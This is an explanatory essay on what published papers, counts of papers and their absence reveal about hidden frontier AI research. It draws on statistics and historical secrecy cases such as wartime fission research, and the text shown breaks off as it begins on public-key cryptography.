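# What published AI research reveals about the frontier of AI capability

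## What the frontier is and how AI research becomes public

Research on artificial intelligence reaches the public mostly as papers that researchers post online, free to read and not yet reviewed by a journal. arXiv, the main website for these papers, received a record 42,152 in October 2026 across all the sciences it covers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Computer science alone accounted for 136,823 papers in 2025, according to the site's *Article statistics for 2025*, and thousands of those each month were about AI.

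Someone who read all the published research on AI would know a good deal about the field but would probably still have to guess about the best systems, because of who builds them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter in a yearly survey of the field, found that companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 and that the most capable models are now the least transparent. For several of the largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) no longer disclose the training code, the amount of data, how long the training ran, or the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

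### Three meanings of "the frontier"

People in the field use "the frontier" to refer to the most advanced AI, which can mean at least three things. The *internal frontier* is the most capable AI systems anywhere, including those no outsider can use. The *released frontier* is the most capable AI systems that the public can use. *Published methods* are the techniques that researchers have described publicly in enough detail for a competent outside team to use.

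On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with charts that included three models the company had not released. The charts gave outsiders a rare look at the gap between Anthropic's internal and released models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The newest internal model, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's general ability into a single score. Fable 5.2, the best publicly available Claude model, scored 179.4. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the tests itself, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

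Using Fable 5.2 teaches a customer almost nothing about how to build it, so its capabilities don't show what published methods can achieve. OLMo is a better guide to what public knowledge can produce, because the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes the models along with their data and code. Stanford HAI found that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks (standard tests), with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The result is impressive, but the comparison is dated because Grok 4 came out in July 2025, more than a year before Fable 5.2.

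The internal frontier, the released frontier and published methods need not move together. A company that delays a launch widens the gap between the internal and released frontiers. If it then launches the model without explaining it, published methods do not advance. Published methods can even be ahead in some areas, as when a university group posts an idea that no large laboratory has yet tried at full scale.

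### From an experiment to the public

Suppose a researcher at one of these companies finds a way to make training cheaper. At first the finding exists only as an internal write-up, perhaps a memo or a chart with a few messages to colleagues. Many findings are never published, often because the experiment was small, the trick works only with the company's own code, or nobody has time to write a paper. If the researcher wants to publish, the company reviews the draft and weighs what rivals could learn from it. Managers may approve the draft, ask for cuts, delay it or reject it.

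Outsiders seldom see that decision, but OpenAI's chief scientist described one in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well each generation of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predicts text. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's own figures and remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Both companies published their figures as posts on their websites, so someone who read only papers would have missed them.

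A finding that gets through review can take several forms, which differ a good deal in what they leave out.

| Form | What it usually contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint: a paper posted before or without peer review | The method, the experiments and the results | Any check by independent experts; in company papers, often the data and code |
| Conference paper | Much the same, after reviewers have read it and asked for changes | Work from the last several months |
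| Technical report: a developer's own account of a model | Benchmark scores and, for some models, the design and training | For most closed models, the size, the data and the training recipe |
| System card: a developer's report on a model's tested abilities and risks | Test results and a description of the safeguards | How the developer built the model |
| Blog post | The main result and a chart or two | The detail that another team would need to repeat the work |
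| Product release | The model itself, for users to try | Any account of how it works |

Preprints and conference papers are therefore the place to look for methods. Readers who want to know how capable a model is will usually learn more from its system card or from using it.

Some disclosures are briefer than any in the table. 机器之心 reported that on the day of Kaplan's article, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. He added that most of the Claude models of 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Laws in California and New York use that number to decide which models count as frontier models, so the correction mattered beyond Anthropic.

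A finding may also come out in no form at all, and then outsiders have nothing to count.

### Why AI relies on preprints

In most sciences, a paper counts as published once a journal has accepted it, which can take a year or more. Computer scientists have long preferred conferences, whose reviewers work to a deadline and usually decide within months. Even that is slow for AI, because new models can come out within months of each other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, so a conference could easily still have been reviewing a paper about Fable 5 when Fable 5.1 came out.

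arXiv does away with most of the wait. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 on a computer under a desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, when it received about ten papers a month. Mathematicians and computer scientists followed gradually, writes Lemire (2026), in *Research paper overload*, an early adopter who values the site because it makes research easy to find without a paywall. Posting is free for authors too, and it puts a public date on an idea, which helps when two teams have the same one.

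Another reason companies took part was that they wanted to hire academics. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that companies attracted academics with larger salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. One result was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer. OpenAI then built its GPT models on that design. The companies have since become more secretive. They still publish many papers, but Daniel Zhang, a Stanford policy manager, told Albergotti that these are less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

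arXiv does not carry out peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a paper fits its subject area and has some scholarly value, and the volume is now overwhelming them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writing for the site, counted 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The site's AI category grew more than sixfold in the last two of those years, according to the blogger Avasthi (2026). AI tools account for part of the rise, since they speed up research and also write papers. Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, relays the site's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who slice one study into several.

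The site has tightened its rules in response:

- Since late 2025, review articles and opinion papers in computer science have had to pass peer review elsewhere first. Ordinary research papers are exempt, as The Decoder noted.
- Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one.
- In May 2026, the site announced one-year bans for people who submit AI-generated junk.
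- Since October 1, 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three under consideration at once.

Submissions reached a record high in the month the last of these rules took effect. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. A more basic problem for anyone trying to gauge the frontier is that submissions grow whether or not the companies with the best models contribute any.

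### Scoring a model

Saying that one model is ahead of another requires a measure of capability. A single benchmark can distinguish the best models only until they all score near the top. Developers also report results on different benchmarks, which makes their models hard to compare.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them, with ECI scores for 264 models. The technique, item response theory, comes from the design of school and university exams. In a common version, each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The predicted score is

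$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and a stronger model should score higher. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. This puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even though few models have been tested on every benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the method, points out that the method also lets a company combine its private tests with public ones. Anthropic's scores and Epoch's are therefore related but not interchangeable.

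Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. To calculate pretraining loss, developers take the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the probability were always one half, the loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as the number of equally likely continuations the model would be choosing between, which in this example is 2.

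Outsiders cannot directly compare loss figures from different companies. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), and no other company has published results on that text. Developers also divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes the score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

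The other limit is that loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking models by loss alone would even put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, because its loss was lower (0.876 against 0.902), but its capability score was only 137.

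### Open-weight models and distillation

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can test it as they like, adapt it, and keep using it even if the developer later withdraws it. They may still know little about how it was made, since a developer can release the parameters and keep the training data and code private.

Open-weight models show what teams outside the leading companies can achieve. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This gap does not necessarily mean that the leading companies' secrets last about four months.

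Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can help an open-weight model catch up with a stronger one. A team can send the strong model many thousands of questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The team's model gains some of the strong model's ability without the team learning how the original developer achieved it. So when an open-weight model catches up, its makers may have read the relevant method in a paper, worked it out themselves, or copied the behavior without finding the method.

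### Three questions about what is private

An outsider wants to know three things about private research: how much of it there is, how far ahead of published research it is, and what kind it is.

The share of its research that a laboratory withholds may not show how far ahead it is. A laboratory might withhold nine in ten of its findings and be only weeks ahead, if most of those are small refinements that its rivals have also made. Another might publish nearly everything but withhold the one technique that makes its models better. The kind of research withheld also matters, because a private method for training models could put its owner further ahead with each new model, whereas a private list of failed experiments mostly saves the owner from repeating them.

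The evidence is also uneven. The date of an unreleased model is some evidence of how far ahead a company is, but very little evidence of how it got there. Papers are by far the most plentiful evidence, and counting them is the easiest way to use them. But a count mainly helps in estimating how much research is private, and it is easy to misread even for that purpose.

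## What can be inferred from a count of papers, and from their absence

The number of papers a laboratory publishes depends on how many results it has and on what share of them it releases:

$$\text{papers published} = \text{total results} \times \text{share published}$$

Suppose a laboratory publishes 1,000 papers in a year. It might have produced 1,000 results and published them all, or produced 10,000 and published a tenth. An outsider cannot tell from the count alone how many results the laboratory withheld.

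Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate an animal population, or the number of civilians killed in a war, from incomplete lists. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out that a single count has to be used to estimate two unknowns, the total and the share of it that was observed. They plotted how well different totals fit an observed count of 100 and found that many combinations fit about equally well. A total of 200 with half observed fits about as well as a total of 10,000 with 1% observed. The best fit is a total of exactly 100 with nothing missing, but only because full observation would always give a count of 100, whereas partial observation could also have given 93 or 108. An analyst who relied on the best fit would therefore always conclude that no research was secret.

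Changes in the count are no easier to interpret. If the laboratory's papers rise from 1,000 to 1,200, it may have produced 20% more results. Or it may have doubled its results from 10,000 to 20,000 while cutting the share it publishes from 10% to 6%. Delays before publication distort the trend further.

Comparing topics doesn't solve the problem, because a company may publish more readily on some topics than on others. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Lennart Finke tried to estimate the share of research that three companies devote to safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model sort the titles by topic. Readers objected that the companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable. If a laboratory had 100 safety results and 100 capability results, and published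 80 of the safety results but only 20 of the capability results, safety would make up 80% of its papers but half of its research. Finke had already described the exercise as an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to the quantity of interest.

### The best result and the number of results

One participant in that discussion expected that outsiders would at least see the successful results, perhaps six months late. For anyone interested in the frontier, this assumption matters most, because the frontier depends on the best system or method that exists, however many lesser ones there are.

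Suppose a laboratory ranks 100 results by value, withholds the top ten, and publishes a paper on each of the other 90. If it had withheld ten at random instead, it would still have published 90 papers, but there would be a 90% chance that its best result was among them.

If researchers withheld nine-tenths of their results at random, outsiders could still judge the best work fairly well. If the value of results follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 should lie about 3.85 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a random 1,000 about 3.24. Outsiders would therefore underestimate the best result by about 0.6 standard deviations. The error would be larger if a few results were worth far more than all the rest, which seems likely in AI research.

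Companies have a reason to withhold the results that would help their rivals most. Published work therefore differs systematically from unpublished work, and the resulting distortion is called a *selection effect*. In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 results and is less likely to publish a result the more commercially valuable it is.

| Type of result | Number | Value of each | Chance of publication | Expected papers |
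|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 1 | 50% | 450 |
| Useful | 90 | 10 | 20% | 18 |
| Major | 10 | 100 | 5% | 0.5 |

Outsiders would see about 47% of the results but only 24% of the total value. The average published result would be worth about half as much as the average result overall, so outsiders who judged the laboratory by its typical paper would underrate it. In six years out of ten, none of the major results would appear.

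Companies consider more than a finding's value to rivals when deciding whether to publish it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes a literature on AI security that favors attacks over defenses. Academics can publish an attack because it exposes a weakness in a product, but the company that fixes the weakness gains little by explaining how. The paper cites researchers who knew of no industry defenses against several forms of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Companies may well use such defenses without publishing them.

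Companies may also favor results that make them look good. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares this with the tobacco industry, whose published research presented smoking more favorably than independent studies did. A company can mislead readers this way without fabricating anything, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect without the company's internal records.

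The organizations that publish the most papers do not necessarily have the best models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft had the most, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top five, although *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) had found that their training runs matched or surpassed Google's.

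The frontier of AI capability must be at least as high as the best published result. A single disclosure can raise this lower bound more than thousands of ordinary papers, as Kaplan's charts of Anthropic's unreleased models did. Papers don't establish an upper bound, so an outsider who finds nothing above a certain level still has to decide what that absence means.

### When a laboratory publishes nothing

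When no papers appear on a topic, some people conclude that there is nothing to report, and others that somebody is hiding something.

Historians have long argued over the first inference, for instance when an ancient author fails to mention an event. The philosopher Timothy McGrew broke it down into three questions, which Milstead applies to the early history of the Gospels in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. If the event had happened, would the author have noticed it? Would the author then have recorded it? And would the record have survived? Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that a real event would have left a surviving record.

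If three independent steps must all occur for an event to leave a record that we find, and each has a probability of 0.9, the chance of finding a record is about 73%. Finding none should then raise confidence that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each probability is 0.67, the chance of finding a record is 30%, and confidence rises only to 59%. An argument from silence can therefore be weak even when every step in it is more likely than not.

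In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *How much has discovery accelerated?* that it had found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimization, the search for more efficient procedures. This puzzled METR because in January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported advances on all five optimization problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing power. AI companies had also repeatedly announced efficiencies that their own tools had found internally.

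McGrew's questions suggest why the public record might have lagged. Researchers at a company would almost certainly notice a large acceleration, and anything they posted about it would probably survive, but the company may not publish the details. If, as a guess, the probability is 95% for noticing, 30% for publication and 95% for survival, an undecided outsider who sees nothing published should go from 50% to only 58% confidence that there was no acceleration. Three months later, OpenAI published its loss figures, in which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a recent acceleration. Pretraining loss is a different quantity from the one METR examined in August. Even so, outsiders could measure that acceleration only after the company chose to release the numbers.

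In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made the opposite inference, taking the absence of American papers on nuclear fission as a sign that the research was secret. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when this inference is reasonable.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has a hidden program on some topic. If the program exists, there is a 90% chance that the laboratory will publish nothing on the topic for a year. Let *q* be the chance that it would publish nothing even without a hidden program. After a silent year, the probability that the program exists is

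$$\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{0.10\times 0.90 + 0.90\times q}$$

The probability is 25% if *q* is 30%, and about 83% if *q* is 2%. If the laboratory would be silent 90% of the time anyway, the probability stays at 10%, because the silence carries no information.

An outsider can estimate *q* from the laboratory's past publications. If its papers on the topic appeared at random, averaging *r* a year, the chance of a year with none is *e*<sup>−*r*</sup>. That is 30% for a laboratory that averaged 1.2 papers a year and about 2% for one that averaged four. A silent year is therefore weak evidence of a change at the first laboratory but strong evidence at the second. Even six silent months at the second would raise the probability of a hidden program from 10% to about 42%.

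A lack of new papers from a company is informative only if it used to publish steadily, so readers can learn little from the absence of papers by a company that never publishes. When Semafor's Reed Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, for example, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

### Other reasons for silence

A broken record shows that something changed, but the change may have nothing to do with secrecy:

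- The researchers may have lost interest in the topic or left the laboratory.
- The experiments may have failed, and few people write up failures.
- The work may have moved to a blog or gone straight into a product.

Allowing for even one of these can greatly weaken the inference. If the team at the laboratory that used to publish four papers a year had a 10% chance of dropping the topic for ordinary reasons, the chance of a silent year without a hidden program (*q*) would rise from 2% to about 12%, and the probability of a hidden program would fall from 83% to 46%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An outsider who initially put the probability of a hidden program at 1% instead of 10% would reach only 31%, even with *q* at 2%.

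A count can easily miss work that has moved to another outlet. Finke found a robust decline in safety's share of the posts on Anthropic's main research page and took it as a reason to doubt the company's reputation for safety. A reader replied that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, and listed 15 of them. Finke agreed to add them to a new version. Some or all of the apparent decline may have come from counting only the posts on the main page.

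A company's motives also affect what its silence means. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models a source that wants its audience to believe a claim but is under pressure to be accurate. If such a source stays silent, listeners can reasonably infer that it doesn't believe the claim. So if a company publicizes every benchmark on which its new model leads but omits a well-known one, the model probably did badly on it. This reasoning doesn't apply to training methods, because a company may want to keep an excellent method secret.

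Outsiders often don't know why a company leaves research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports, based on several accounts, that leading companies keep some safety research internal. Its author is confident that this happens but far less sure why, and allows that benign reasons may be enough to explain it.

The 90% chance that a hidden program stays quiet, the other number in the calculation, is also a guess. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. Participants also named pressures that make secrets hard to keep, including the need to earn money from new capabilities, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. If those pressures cut the chance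 of silence from 90% to 50%, the 83% in the example would fall to about 74%.

### Estimating the unseen from overlap

Someone who can compare two incomplete lists can estimate how much is missing from both. Imagine that one laboratory holds 20 results in some field, another holds 30, and six results are on both lists. The first laboratory then holds six of the second's 30, or 20%. If the second laboratory's results are a fair sample of everything there is to find, the first should hold about 20% of everything. Since it has 20 results, the total must be about 100. In general, if the laboratories hold *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> results and share *m*, the total *N* is

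$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

The two laboratories have 44 different results between them, which leaves about 56 that neither has found.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists catch animals, mark and release them, and then count how many of the marked animals turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. They use it to estimate how many relevant papers two people searching the literature have both missed.

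When two lists have few results in common, the estimated total is very uncertain. Lists of 20 and 30 with six in common give an estimate of 100, but one shared result more or fewer would change it to 86 or 120. Webster and Kemp derived exact formulas for the uncertainty, assuming that every possible total is equally likely beforehand. For these lists, their formulas give an average of about 138 and a standard deviation of about 66.

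The same arithmetic could in principle give an estimate of how many results a single laboratory is withholding, if its results came out by two separate routes. Suppose it had published 20 results, former employees had described 30, and six were in both groups. The laboratory would have about 100 results in all, about 80 of them unpublished.

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an item on one list is no more or less likely than any other item to be on the second. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan*, which used the method on a population that is hard to count, explains that the estimate is too low if being on one list makes an item more likely to be on the other, and too high if it makes the item less likely to be there.

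AI laboratories work on the same benchmarks, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they probably share more results than chance would produce. In the example, if the second laboratory had copied ideas from the first and they shared 12 results instead of six, the estimate would drop from 100 to 50. The employees' accounts could also understate the hidden part, because people who leave a company may feel freer to discuss work that it has already published.

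Researchers can also reach the same result without copying each other. Two teams solved the same problem in quantum cryptography with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and posted their papers three hours apart, according to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*. One of the solvers, the MIT student Seyoon Ragavan, had failed at the problem a couple of years earlier and returned to it after seeing it raised at a talk, Scientific American reported. Sharing a target and a tool made the teams more likely to match than chance alone would, so the match is not good evidence that few such results were left to find.

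Some results are also easier to find than others, which has the same effect as copying. Suppose a field contains 20 easy results and 180 hard ones, and each of two laboratories finds 80% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each would have 25 results, and they would share about 13, nearly all of them easy. The formula would give a total of about 47 instead of 200. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) uses the example of rabbits to explain that when some are harder to catch than others, no amount of data can rule out a large number that nobody has caught. In AI, the equivalent of a hard-to-catch rabbit would be a method that only a company with enormous computing power could discover.

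A laboratory may avoid a topic on which a rival is strong, and a team may abandon a paper when somebody else publishes the idea first. Both reduce the overlap between published lists and make the estimated total too high. But copying and shared targets increase the overlap, and they seem likely to have the larger effect among the leading companies, so an estimate based on those companies' overlap would probably be too low.

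Software security shows how difficult this is even with good records. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 security flaws and found that 12.7% of them had been discovered by more than one party. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. They lowered their first figures for Chrome and Firefox, partly because some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were automatic duplicates or repeat reports from the same person. They also warn that different groups look for different flaws, since an intelligence agency can combine several minor ones that a less capable attacker would ignore.

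A leak gave Herr and colleagues a rough check on how often other people discover the flaws in a secret collection. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers released US National Security Agency hacking tools that exploited five serious flaws, one of which other people had already discovered. Herr and colleagues caution against relying on the resulting 20% rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its collection leaked. The sample is also so small that it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 70%.

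*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether the other two are independent. With three laboratories, an analyst could see whether results held by the first two were unusually common in the third and adjust for the pattern. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that the analyst must still assume something about how the items on no list relate to the rest, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Models that fit the observed lists equally well can give very different totals. If the analyst cannot justify any assumption, they advise against giving an estimate.

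### What outsiders would need to know

The count identity has two unknowns, so an independent estimate of either would let us estimate the hidden amount. We could start with staff numbers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the number of people relevant to developing frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands. If a company had 2,000 researchers who each produced one to five results a year, it would have 2,000 to 10,000 results a year. If it published 500 papers that year, it would be releasing 5% to 25% of its work. Most of the uncertainty comes from output per person, which only the company can measure well and which will change as AI systems do more of the research.

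A company's computing power could put an upper limit on its unpublished work. Dividing the computing power it uses for experiments by the amount a typical experiment needs gives the most experiments it could have run, and the size of its largest training run limits how capable its best hidden model could be. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research. Outsiders may also misjudge how much computing power a company uses, as McCandlish said they often do for Claude. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gaps in public knowledge are especially wide for models used only internally.

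Later disclosures are the most direct evidence because they let outsiders measure the share of results that was published at the time. Suppose a company opened its complete records for 2023, and they showed that it had published 60 of its 400 results, or 15%. If that share had stayed the same, 90 papers this year would imply 600 results, but if it had fallen to 5%, they would imply 1,800. Outsiders could also judge from the records how valuable the withheld results were, which they can't do from a count of papers. The records would have to be complete, because a company that chose which old secrets to release would again be selecting what outsiders see. Governments have opened some of their archives on secret research, decades late, and historians can compare what researchers in those programs knew with what was in print.

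## Cases in which hidden research later came to light

Nuclear fission is the best-documented case. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses physicists' private papers and interviews to trace how a few of them tried to stop publication of fission research in 1939, failed, and succeeded the following year.

### Fission, 1939–40

In December 1938, scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He now proposed this restriction to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear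 physicist at Columbia University, who dismissed it.

Szilard was himself an outsider trying to work out what a rival group knew. As he later remembered it, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris that said the French physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard concluded that Joliot was studying fission. Joliot's group was indeed doing so by then, but the telegram may well have been about something else, because Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, after the telegram's addressee had left Paris.

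On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing. He said he would send a cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay printing them.

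At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

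Joliot decided to publish. He believed in open science, and his team expected somebody else to publish first if they held back, which could have cost them funding for nuclear power. They also doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated manuscripts away from Germany and the Soviet Union. A news report had added to the pressure by wrongly crediting the discovery to the Washington group, which had seen only stray neutrons that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

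The French team's next paper, published on April 22, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard could withhold only his own work, and in February 1940 he held back a paper on how to build a reactor. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* published a letter from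 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described without noticing its connection to chain reactions.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, stopped such publications that same month. As head of a new National Research Council subcommittee, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee released the papers it considered harmless and circulated the others privately, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks, without government involvement, it controlled everything American journals printed on fission.

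### What the censorship hid

Weart lists the main discoveries that led to the atomic bomb and separates those that physicists published from those they kept to themselves.

| Discovery | Date | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha particles and neutrons can make elements radioactive | 1934 | Yes |
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Yes |
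| Each fission releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | Yes |
| Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that splits | March 1939 | Yes |
| A reactor will work if it has a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | No |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can produce plutonium | Spring 1940 | No |
| It is possible to isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb | Spring 1940 | No |

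Five of the nine discoveries were public, and from those outsiders would have understood why a chain reaction was possible. The last two discoveries on the list, which led to the bombs that destroyed Nagasaki and Hiroshima, were both secret. Counting the public discoveries therefore overstates how much outsiders knew of what mattered.

The four secrets also differed in how much they helped the people who kept them. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a reactor was possible, so hiding that result gave nobody much of a lead. The result on carbon was far more valuable because other countries did not have it.

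A moderator is a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and it is useful only if it absorbs very few of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it extremely low. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

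Later in 1940, German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They had no published figure to check it against. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. He also notes that Soviet, French and British scientists had neglected carbon. Some historians give the error less weight. They point out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realized that impurities could explain the bad result, and that the army still preferred deuterium because of cost.

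The German scientists could not have inferred the American figure from its absence in published work, because nobody had ever published measurements of carbon regularly enough for a gap to be noticeable.

### Flerov's letter to Stalin

Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in the United States, Britain and Germany. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and he knew how busy the field had been. In April 1942, as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, he wrote to Stalin about the missing papers and urged the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb without delay.

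Georgy Flyorov was right that physicists had deliberately stopped publishing on nuclear fission. American physicists had been withholding papers for nearly two years, and by 1942 both the American and British governments were working toward a bomb. Silence is good evidence of hidden research in a case like this, where many people had published steadily in a field and all stopped at once.

Yet Flerov could not have learned from the silence how far the Americans had got. The American papers on fission stopped in the summer of 1940, when the government's uranium committee was almost inactive and physicists were censoring themselves out of fear of what might be possible. Anyone who inferred a large American bomb program then would have been wrong. Even when Flerov wrote, nobody had built a working reactor, and Fermi's group in Chicago built the first that December, using carbon.

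German scientists had also stopped publishing their fission research, but their program never produced a working reactor. Flerov would have found the same gap in German journals as in American ones, although the United States was three years from a bomb and Germany was never close.

Stalin's government had better evidence than Flerov's. In the autumn of 1941, months before he wrote his letter, Soviet spies had obtained a secret British report on the feasibility of a uranium bomb. The government restarted uranium research in September 1942, but historians doubt that the letter was the main reason. Spies later supplied measurements and designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. The Americans had tested theirs in July 1945, about four years earlier. Their lead would probably have been longer if the Soviets had only had published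 research to rely on.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Intelligence agencies rarely publish, which makes their discoveries much harder to detect. Public-key cryptography is the standard example. It lets people who have never met communicate in secret, because each can publish the key for encrypting messages and keep the key for decrypting them private. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed it in 1976. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, the system that made the idea famous.

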